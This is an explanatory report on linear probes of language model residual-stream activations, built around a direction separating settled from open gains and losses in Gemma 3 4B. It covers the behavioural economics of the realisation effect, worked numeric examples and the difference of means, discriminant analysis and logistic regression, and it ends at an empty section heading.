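# Linear Probes for Outcome Status and Other Features in Language Model Activations

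## Activations, directions and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. It multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given stage of its computation, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) uses a probe on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, to separate prompts in which a gain or loss is settled from prompts in which it is still open.

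### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. At this point, "bat" has the same embedding in a story about baseball as in one about caves.

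The rest of the model (nearly always a transformer, the standard design since 2017) is a stack of layers that revise these vectors. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "bat" can come to reflect an earlier "baseball". An MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on each position separately, a division of labour that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) sets out. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. For the token at position t, one layer does the following, in a simplified version of the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*:

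xₜ′ = xₜ + Attention(x₁, …, xₜ)

xₜ″ = xₜ′ + MLP(xₜ′)

The result, xₜ″, is the input to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. What layer 3 adds stays available at layer 20 unless a block in between cancels it by adding its negative. Models differ in the details. Gemma 3 rescales each block's input, and rescales the block's output before adding it to the stream, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), but the addition remains. The stream is also the only channel between layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition, so it is the natural place to attach a probe.

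In this report, an activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. The list ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 50 tokens gives 1,600 activations. Getting a single activation per prompt requires choosing a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because each token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last can depend on the whole prompt. The usual alternative is to average over all the tokens.

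### Directions and projections

Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to stand for "settled". Nothing in the architecture singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, although the individual numbers would change. The rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so researchers look for directions instead of single coordinates.

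A direction is a vector in activation space, usually scaled to length one. The projection of an activation x onto a direction v is their dot product,

x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_d v_d,

where d is the number of values in the activation. When v has length one, the projection measures how far x extends along v. However long the activation, the outcome is one number.

Suppose, for illustration, that activations had only three numbers and that someone had already found a direction for settled outcomes, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its length is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1. Here are four invented prompts with invented activations:

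| Prompt | Outcome | Activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|---|
| You sold the shares and took a loss of 200 francs. | settled | (4, 1, 1) | 2.4 + 0 + 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Your shares are down 200 francs and you still hold them. | open | (0, 1, 2) | 0 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |
| You cashed out and left the casino 200 francs poorer. | settled | (1, 6, 4) | 0.6 + 0 + 3.2 = 3.8 |
| You are 200 francs down and still at the table. | open | (2, 6, −1) | 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4 |

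Classifying prompts by their projections requires a threshold. The settled prompts average 3.5 and the open ones 1.0, so the midpoint, 2.25, is a reasonable choice. Calling everything above 2.25 "settled" classifies all four prompts correctly. No threshold on a single coordinate would do this. The first coordinate is 4 and 1 for the settled prompts and 0 and 2 for the open ones, and the third overlaps in the same way. The second differs between shares and casino, and the direction gives it zero weight. With a threshold of 3.5, the first prompt would be misclassified, even though the order of the projections would be the same. Four correct answers are weak evidence, however, because the threshold comes from the same four prompts.

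In general, a linear probe computes w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts the property when the sum is above zero. With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −2.25, this is the classifier above. The direction is w divided by its length, and the threshold is −b divided by the same length. Many probes also apply a logistic function to the sum, which converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The cutoff is then 0.5, and the predictions don't change. Researchers compute the weights from labelled prompts, either by averaging the activations of each class or by fitting a classifier to the activations.

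The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and each block's output, so its projection onto a direction is the sum of their projections. Nanda and colleagues point out that a researcher can therefore split the projection into these contributions and trace where in the model it came from.

### What "linearly decodable" means

A property is linearly decodable from a set of activations when a linear probe can predict it above chance on prompts not used to build the probe. The claim applies only to the model and the location in it that the activations came from. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted an answer the model had memorised. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the two cases using the last token's activation. Probes in the early layers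 did no better than chance. Accuracy rose above chance at around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at around layer 14.

How well a probe can decode a property also depends on how the researcher defines it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on nothing but sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, while probes that were small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. A year later, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or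 white, and accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%.

The Othello result also suggests that the flexible probe computed each disc's colour itself from information in the model's activations. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. A small neural network can work out the colour by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) observes that a network never adds information about its input as it processes it, so anything a late layer holds about a prompt was already in the raw tokens. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover a property from the input before the model had done any work on it. This is a serious problem for powerful probes and the main reason to prefer linear ones. The paper compares a photograph of a lion with a printout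 of raw hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to escape the lion. A network's layers make information easier to use, and a linear probe measures that ease because it can do so little computation itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do by memorising. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen tag. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. On parts of speech, the two kinds of probe scored almost the same, 97.2% for the linear probe and 97.3% for a small neural network. On the random tags, the linear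 probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. The neural network's success on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network did nearly as well on tags with no linguistic content.

Pimentel and co-authors argued in 2020 against the preference for simple probes, on the grounds that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. They are right about that quantity, but researchers studying language models seldom want to measure it. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), for instance, uses linear probes for diagnostic clarity, even though other classifiers might predict better. The transformer architecture provides another argument for linear probes. According to Elhage and colleagues, a transformer's blocks take their input from the residual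 stream through linear maps, so whatever a linear probe finds is at least in a form that the next block could pick up in one step.

Even so, restricting a probe to linear functions only partly protects against misleading results. A linear probe can still memorise a good deal, as the 71.2% score on random tags shows. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found in a simulation that a linear probe could recover the variables behind the input nearly perfectly even from an untrained network, once the network was about 100 units wide.

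### A short history

The earliest probing studies may be those of Köhn and of Gupta and co-authors, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" for linear classifiers that they attached to image-recognition networks layer by layer. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with almost no rises in between. Over the next few years computational linguists applied the method to translation systems, sentence embeddings and language models, looking mostly for parts of speech and syntax. In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a critical review of this work, Belinkov found that researchers had taken good accuracy as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the words, and he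 urged them to add baselines, control tasks and interventions on the model. By then researchers were turning to larger models and less grammatical properties. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, because a probe reuses the model's own activations and so needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that a second language model would. Their best probes are not linear, which is reasonable because catching attackers doesn't require knowing which part of the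 system did the computing.

### Three questions about a probe

Much of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that fit the hypothesis, such as the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. It also lists some that do not, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

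Finding a direction with a probe does not show that the model uses it, which Belinkov regards as a main limitation of the method. Developers train the model to predict text, and someone else later trains the probe to predict a label. The model's own output plays no part in the probe's score, so the probe can score well even if the model does not use the direction. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma that separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts, but adding it to the model's activations did not reliably change the risks the model chose to take. A probe may also detect something other than what its label names. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes failed on sentences as simple as negations, which makes it doubtful that those probes had picked up truth.

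Any such direction raises three questions. Can a probe detect the property in activations from prompts it was not trained on? Is that property the one the researchers named, or something that tends to accompany it, such as the past tense or the word "sold"? Does the model use the direction?

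## What outcome status means

Outcome status is whether a text presents an event, such as a gain or loss, as settled, still open, hypothetical or ruled out. It is separate from the amount gained or lost, so a loss of 200 francs can have any of these statuses.

"Outcome status" covers several distinctions that are easy to confuse. The table gives a matched pair for each, meaning two prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest.

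| Distinction | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Realised or paper | Your shares fell by 200 francs and you sold them. | Your shares fell by 200 francs and you kept them. |
| Actual or hypothetical | Your shares have fallen by 200 francs. | Suppose your shares have fallen by 200 francs. |
| Actual or counterfactual | Because you bought the shares, you lost 200 francs. | If you had bought the shares, you would have lost 200 francs. |
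| Past or future | You lost 200 francs on the shares last week. | You will lose 200 francs on the shares next week. |
| Possible or impossible | You could still lose 200 francs on the shares. | You can no longer lose 200 francs on the shares. |

A hypothetical doesn't commit itself on whether the loss happened, while a counterfactual implies that it didn't.

"Realised" and "paper" are investors' terms. A realised outcome is one whose account is closed, usually because money has changed hands. A paper outcome exists now but can still change, because its account is open. Someone whose shares have fallen by 200 francs is already poorer, since the shares would now sell for 200 francs less. A paper loss is therefore actual, though unsettled, and the difference between realised and paper losses is separate from the difference between actual and hypothetical ones. For example, "Suppose you sold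 the shares at a loss of 200 francs" describes a realised but hypothetical loss, while "Your shares are down 200 francs" describes an actual paper loss. A probe that separates realised from paper losses won't necessarily separate actual losses from imagined ones.

### Why settlement matters to people

Economists had long disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss, since studies had found both. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciled the findings by showing that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. Imas counts a loss as realised when money, or another medium of value, moves between accounts.

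In Imas's first experiment, participants made four bets in a row on the roll of a die. A bet paid seven times the stake if the participant's lucky number came up and nothing otherwise. After the third bet, participants in the "realised" group handed any money they had lost to the experimenter, while those in the "paper" group only learned their balance. Among people who had lost all three bets, the average stake rose by 23 cents on the fourth bet in the paper group and fell by 15 cents in the realised group. The bet returned about 1.17 times the stake on average, so anyone who cared only about expected winnings would have staked the maximum every time, in either group.

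### Mental accounts and breaking even

The usual explanation is that people keep mental accounts, an idea that Richard Thaler developed in the 1980s. A mental account is a running tally for one episode, such as an evening at the casino or a holding in one company. People judge outcomes within an account together, and closing the account resets the tally to zero.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, combine this with loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In their model a franc lost normally counts λ times as much as a franc won. While an earlier loss is still open, however, each franc that reduces it also counts λ times, because it undoes a loss. For someone who is L francs down, a win of X francs, where X is at least L, is worth

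λL + (X − L) if the account is open, and X if it is closed.

Suppose you are 200 francs down and can stake 40 francs on the die. One face wins you 240 francs after subtracting the stake, and the other five lose you 40. Let λ be 2, close to the averages of 1.8 to 2.1 that Merkle and colleagues measured in their participants. Adding up the six equally likely faces gives:

Closed account: 240 − 5 × (2 × 40) = −160

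Open account: (2 × 200 + 40) − 5 × (2 × 40) = +40

The bet is unattractive once the loss is settled and attractive while it is open, although the money at stake is identical.

The model predicts a similar effect for gains. A loss that only reduces open winnings counts once instead of twice. For someone 200 francs up, the bet is worth 240 − 5 × 40 = +40 with the account open and 240 − 5 × 80 = −160 with it closed.

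The model does not produce a special attraction to reaching exactly zero, since every franc up to the old loss counts the same. Merkle and colleagues take this break-even motive from other research, which suggests that people get a burst of satisfaction when they realise an outcome. If so, it matters a good deal whether an account that is about to close ends above or below zero.

### How well the effect holds up

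Merkle and colleagues repeated the die experiment with 203 participants, who could stake up to 2 euros a round. They also looked at people who were ahead after three rounds, both in their own data and in Imas's. The table shows how the average stake changed from the third round to the fourth, in dollars for Imas's participants and in euros for Merkle's.

| Earlier outcome | Data | Paper | Realised | Gap |
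|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Imas | +0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Loss | Merkle and colleagues | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gain | Imas | +0.47 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| Gain | Merkle and colleagues | +0.13 | −0.09 | 0.22 |

The gap for losses shrank to less than half its original size and was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.12), although it was in the pooled data. The fall after realised losses was close to Imas's figure, but the rise after paper losses, which the break-even story is meant to explain, largely disappeared. The effect for gains was significant in both datasets, but Imas's had only 24 people who were ahead. A more direct test also supports the cushion idea, since 11 of the 12 people who were up by less than 2 euros on paper staked no more than they had won. People with realised losses staked 22 cents less in the last round than in the first, which fits the model badly because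 a closed account should have returned them to where they started.

The effect also seems to need a bet with a small chance of a large win. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 participants in total. In one, the bet had an even chance of paying 2.33 times the stake. In the other, it had a five in six chance of paying 1.4 times the stake. Neither experiment found a significant realisation effect, for losses or for gains. In the even-odds experiment, a single win could not always recover all earlier losses. People with paper losses who could still break even raised their stakes by 11 cents on average, while those who no longer could lowered theirs by 38 cents. This fits the break-even motive, but the second group had only 22 people and the difference was not significant.

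In *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021) looked for the effect in the slot-machine records of individual casino customers. They treated gains and losses as paper during a visit and as realised once the customer left. Within a visit, customers took more risk after both losses and gains, especially large ones. On later visits, they took less risk if they had previously lost a comparatively large amount, while small losses and gains made no difference. The agreement with laboratory results is valuable because these were real gamblers betting their own money. But leaving a casino also gives people time to cool off, so settlement may not be the only reason they became more cautious.

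### Hard cases

Imas defines realisation by a transfer, whereas the explanation depends on whether people regard the matter as closed. The two criteria usually agree, but they differ for a refundable payment. If you pay 200 francs for a ticket that you can return until Friday, the money has moved but you can still get it back. "Paper" is the better label until Friday, because the prospect of recovery drives the effect in people. Conversely, if you sign a binding contract to sell shares next week at a loss of 200 francs, no money has moved but the loss can no longer change, so by the same reasoning it is realised.

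Selling a share and reinvesting the proceeds is harder to label. The sale realises the loss on the old share, but the mental account stays open if the seller sees the new share as a chance to win the money back. Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024) tested a similar transfer in *A Clean Slate*, with 689 gamblers who were losing after six simulated bets. Half of them cashed out of one gambling website and deposited the remaining funds on another, while the rest continued on the same site. Cashing out significantly reduced the next bet among people without gambling problems, but not among people who had gambling problems or were at risk of them, so a transfer does not close the account for everyone. For a prompt about such a sale, the researcher has to decide whether the label refers to the old share or the new one.

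A settled loss can also be part of a hypothetical story, as in "Imagine that you sold the shares at a loss of 200 francs". The loss is realised within the story, but the story itself is hypothetical. All the losses in Walsh and Barkett's prompts are like this, since no francs changed hands, and the two prompts in a pair differ only in what happens within the story. Imagined transfers can also affect people. In a second experiment, Imas told online participants that their losses would move to a different account, and the realisation effect appeared again. Merkle and colleagues reproduced an online version in which participants typed the word "closed", but found that modest changes to the design, such as how the last round related to the first three, could eliminate the effect.

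Each distinction gives a label for each case. In the last column, the possible or impossible event is getting the 200 francs back.

| Case | Realised or paper | Actual, hypothetical or counterfactual | Past or future | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, refundable until Friday | paper | actual | past payment | possible |
| Contract to sell at a loss next week | realised | actual | future sale | impossible |
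| Share sold at a loss, proceeds reinvested | realised for the old share, paper for the new | actual | past sale | possible only through the new share |
| Imagined sale at a loss | realised | hypothetical | past within the story | impossible within the story |

Walsh and Barkett's prompts also cover reimbursements, budgets, academic results and project outcomes. Academic results seldom involve a transfer of money, so "closed" must mean something looser there, such as "final".

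### Language models and counterfactual wording

Most behavioural research on how language models handle unreal events concerns "if" sentences. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models openings such as "If cats were vegetarians", followed by a sentence about what families would feed them. They then compared the probabilities of the endings "fish" and "cabbages". On the larger of two test sets, GPT-3 preferred the ending that fit the imagined world, such as "cabbages", in 71.3% of items. It preferred that same ending in 2.5% of items when the opening stated a real-world fact instead, such as that cats are carnivores.

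The trigger word "vegetarians" alone could make "cabbages" more likely, even if a model doesn't understand counterfactuals. To test this, Li, Yu and Ettinger kept the opening and began the next sentence with "In reality", which made "fish" correct. GPT-3's preference for the imagined-world ending fell to 28.0%. GPT-2's only fell from 53.7% to 51.9%, and RoBERTa's from 61.4% to 57.3%, so these two models were mostly following the trigger word.

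Another test used unspecified pets, so general knowledge could not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they eat fish, and "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that they eat cabbages. GPT-3 chose "fish" in 47.6% of items after "if" and 32.2% after "because", while BERT chose it in 53.0% after either word. GPT-3 did better on a small set of sentences adapted from a psychology experiment. In one, a student loan had not arrived, and the reader should infer that Helen is worried about her bank balance. Li, Yu and Ettinger suspect that these sentences were easier because their trigger words were associated with both endings, so the effects cancelled out.

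Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, found related errors in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They invented a people, the Zogloxians, so that the models could not answer from memory. The models nearly always answered correctly when they were given a plain statement that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights and asked what the Zogloxians fought for. They often still answered "women's rights" when the text was changed to state that the Zogloxians "might have" fought for them, or would have done so in a more progressive society, although they should have declined to answer. In 94.64% of ChatGPT's errors on negated, doubtful and hypothetical texts, the model ignored the wording that made the claim negated, doubtful or hypothetical. Better instructions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

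*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and, in late 2025, 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the 50 euros. People answered "no" to such questions more than 88% of the time, because they took "if" to mean "only if". The models did about as well as people on control questions, where the condition was true, but much worse when it was false. On the false-condition questions, Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer 97% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%.

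A model could score low by following strict logic, so the low scores do not show that models still mistake "if" for fact. Mary's promise logically leaves open whether Paul got the money for some other reason, but a model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong. Morosi and colleagues describe GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten other models as keeping closely to the logical meaning. Eight models treated "if" as "only if" throughout, even in sentences like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Gemma 3 4B, the model that Walsh and Barkett probed, did so only some of the time.

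## How a direction is computed from labelled prompts

To find a direction for outcome status, a researcher writes prompts with known labels, runs the model on them and records one activation per prompt at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then centres the activations, fits a direction to them and, if the probe must classify individual prompts, sets a threshold. Choices at most of these steps can change the direction.

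### Matched pairs

The simplest way to fit a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other. Walsh and Barkett computed their direction for Gemma 3 4B this way, from 756 matched pairs:

v = μ_settled − μ_open,

where μ is the average activation of a class. With matched pairs, v is also the average of the differences within the pairs. For example, the four invented prompts used earlier to illustrate projections form two pairs, one about shares and one about a casino:

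Shares: (4, 1, 1) − (0, 1, 2) = (4, 0, −1)

Casino: (1, 6, 4) − (2, 6, −1) = (−1, 0, 5)

Average: (1.5, 0, 2)

Dividing the average by its length, 2.5, gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the direction that the earlier example took as given.

The topic doesn't affect this direction, because the second coordinate is 1 in both prompts about shares and 6 in both prompts about the casino, so it cancels in each subtraction. Subtracting the open shares prompt from the settled casino prompt would give (1, 5, 2), where the largest coordinate is the difference in topic. In a real model the cancellation is only approximate, because selling a share and leaving a casino may not change the activations in the same way. Averaging over many pairs reduces what is left over. Studies vary a lot in how many pairs they use, and the probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* came from only 16.

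Pairing cannot cancel the effect of a word that always accompanies one label. In the example, both open prompts contain the word "still" and neither settled prompt does. If being open shifts an activation by a vector s and "still" shifts it by a vector c, the activations in each pair differ by s + c. The average difference is also s + c, however many pairs of this kind the researcher adds. The only remedy is to write some open prompts without "still" or some settled prompts with it, such as "You sold the shares and are still 200 francs poorer."

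Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, applied this remedy in their labels. They wanted a probe for whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct, but correct answers might also be shorter or more fluent than wrong ones. So they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and wrong answers were equally common in both classes, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word alone could predict the label.

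A researcher can also compute a direction for a suspected confound and compare it with the original direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), two directions computed from genuine instructions to take risks were less similar to each other than a risk direction was to one computed from instructions to produce a large quantity. This similarity between risk and quantity is a particular concern for studies that measure risk-taking by the size of a bet.

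### Layer, token and prompt format

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones from layer 4 to layer 10. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. High accuracy on one kind of prompt therefore does not by itself justify choosing a layer.

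Most researchers try many layers and keep the one that does best on prompts set aside for this purpose. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, did this separately for each property they studied and took the median layer when several tied. The best layer can also depend on the fitting method. For Llama-3.2-3B, Bhandari and colleagues chose layer 26 for the difference of means, 20 for logistic regression and 16 for discriminant analysis.

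The choice of token also matters. Poulis and colleagues end every statement with a full stop and read the activation there. The full stop has the same embedding in every prompt, so any information its activation contains about the rest of the sentence must have come through attention. An average over all tokens also includes the activations at the distinguishing words, such as "sold", which makes it easier for the probe to rely on vocabulary. However, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the last token, the average and all tokens separately in Llama-3.3-70B, and chose the average because it generalised best across kinds of truth.

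A direction computed at one token position may not work at another. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes at the added "True" or "False" and tested them at the end of the bare answer. With Qwen2.5-3B, none did significantly better than chance. Walsh and Barkett report the layer they used (18) but not the token position, which makes their result harder to reproduce.

Chat models take input formatted with a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the researcher applies the template before reading the activations at the final token, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, that token is usually the same marker in every prompt.

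Instructions in the prompt can change the direction considerably. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two formats were almost perpendicular. The bare statements ended in a full stop and the other prompts in a colon, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results. Directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, which suggests that the request for a judgement matters more than its exact wording. Similarly, a direction computed from plain descriptions of losses may fit less well when a request for a bet follows them.

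### Centring and scaling

Centring means subtracting the average training activation from every activation. It doesn't change the difference of means, because the same vector is subtracted from both averages, but it moves the midpoint between the averages of two equally large classes to zero. Poulis and colleagues needed this because their probe had no constant b, so its threshold was always zero. The researcher must subtract the same training average from the activations of new prompts, or the threshold will be in the wrong place.

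Some coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than others, and they can dominate a projection even if they are only weakly related to the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, therefore standardised their activations by centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. The resulting weights apply to the scaled activations, so each weight must be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation to get the direction in the original space. Two directions are only comparable on the same scale, so *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) divides both models' activations by one model's standard deviations before comparing the models' directions.

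### Three ways to fit a direction

Call the settled class 1 and the open class 0. The difference of means is

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

Computing the difference between the class averages requires no assumption about how the activations vary around those averages, but treating it as the best direction for classification does. It is guaranteed to be the best if each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

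Linear discriminant analysis allows the clouds to be wider in some directions than in others:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here C is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The method assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

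But C is hard to estimate. For activations with 3,072 values, it has 4.7 million distinct entries, and inverting it magnifies errors in the smallest variances. When Bhandari and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million, the AUROC of discriminant analysis on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.557 to 0.610. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Researchers with less data use shrinkage, which blends the estimate of C with a simpler matrix.

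Logistic regression fits the labels directly. It turns the score of prompt i into a probability,

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · xᵢ + b)),

and chooses w and b to minimise

J = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of prompts and yᵢ is the label, 1 or 0. The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second, called regularisation, penalises long weight vectors, and α sets how strongly. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), is a linear function of the activation, and nothing about the shape of the clouds.

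Activations have thousands of values, so some direction will often separate the training prompts perfectly. Without the penalty, the first term would then keep falling as the weights grew without limit. When α is very large and the classes are the same size, the direction approaches the difference of means. With a smaller α, the direction can also reflect correlations between coordinates, as in discriminant analysis, but the probe is more likely to overfit.

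Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested how well the three methods distinguish factual from hallucinated text, using three models and three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for discriminant analysis with shrinkage and 0.952 for regularised logistic regression. The activations were not Gaussian in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset, which may be why logistic regression did best.

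The ranking of the methods can change on new data. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on a second set about obscure people and places. With Qwen2.5-3B, the difference of means scored 0.672 on the new questions, against 0.595 for discriminant analysis and 0.591 for logistic regression, though it had been the weakest of the three on the original set. The other two may have fitted correlations specific to that set. However, models often asked for clarification on the new questions, which counted as a wrong answer, so the probes may partly have been detecting those requests.

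Unsupervised methods find a direction without labels, so the researcher still has to find out what the direction represents. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary the most, but this is often not the direction of interest. In Lee and colleagues' data, the difference-of-means direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and co-authors introduced in 2023, makes two versions of each statement, one with "True" added and one with "False", and looks for a direction that classifies the two versions oppositely.

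### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that settled prompts average 2 higher than open ones on both. Within each class, the activations are Gaussian and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. The difference of means is (2, 2). Discriminant analysis divides each entry of this difference by the variance of its coordinate, which gives (2/1, 2/9). Only the direction matters, so we can rescale the two vectors to (1, 1) and (9, 1).

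For any weights (w₁, w₂), the projected class averages differ by 2w₁ + 2w₂, and the projections within each class have variance w₁² + 9w₂².

| Step | Difference of means | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Gap between class averages | 2 + 2 = 4 | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Variance within a class | 1 + 9 = 10 | 81 + 9 = 90 |
| Standard deviation | √10 = 3.16 | √90 = 9.49 |
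| Gap in standard deviations | 4 / 3.16 = 1.26 | 20 / 9.49 = 2.11 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 81% | 93% |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the settled prompt has the higher projection. If the two prompts in a pair vary independently, the difference between their projections has twice the variance of a single projection, and so √2 times the standard deviation. The settled prompt therefore has the higher projection with probability Φ(1.26/√2) = Φ(0.89) = 81% for the difference of means and Φ(2.11/√2) = Φ(1.49) = 93% for discriminant analysis, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Accuracy can be higher on real matched pairs, because variation from a shared topic cancels within the pair.

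Comparing the two members of a pair requires no threshold. For single prompts from equally common classes, the best threshold here is the midpoint between the class averages. Each average is half the gap away from it, so the accuracy is Φ(0.63) = 74% for the difference of means and Φ(1.05) = 85% for discriminant analysis. In general, discriminant analysis uses the constant

b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + log(π₁/π₀),

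where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. The second term makes the probe readier to predict the more common class. In this formula w must be C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) itself, without rescaling.

Standardising the coordinates would have improved the difference of means in this example. Dividing the second coordinate by 3, its standard deviation within a class, changes the gap to (2, 2/3) and makes both variances 1. The difference of means then also separates the classes by 2.11 standard deviations. This works because the coordinates in the example are uncorrelated, whereas the coordinates of real activations are correlated. When Bhandari and colleagues made discriminant analysis ignore all correlations, its AUROC on validation data fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

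### Reading direction and displacement direction

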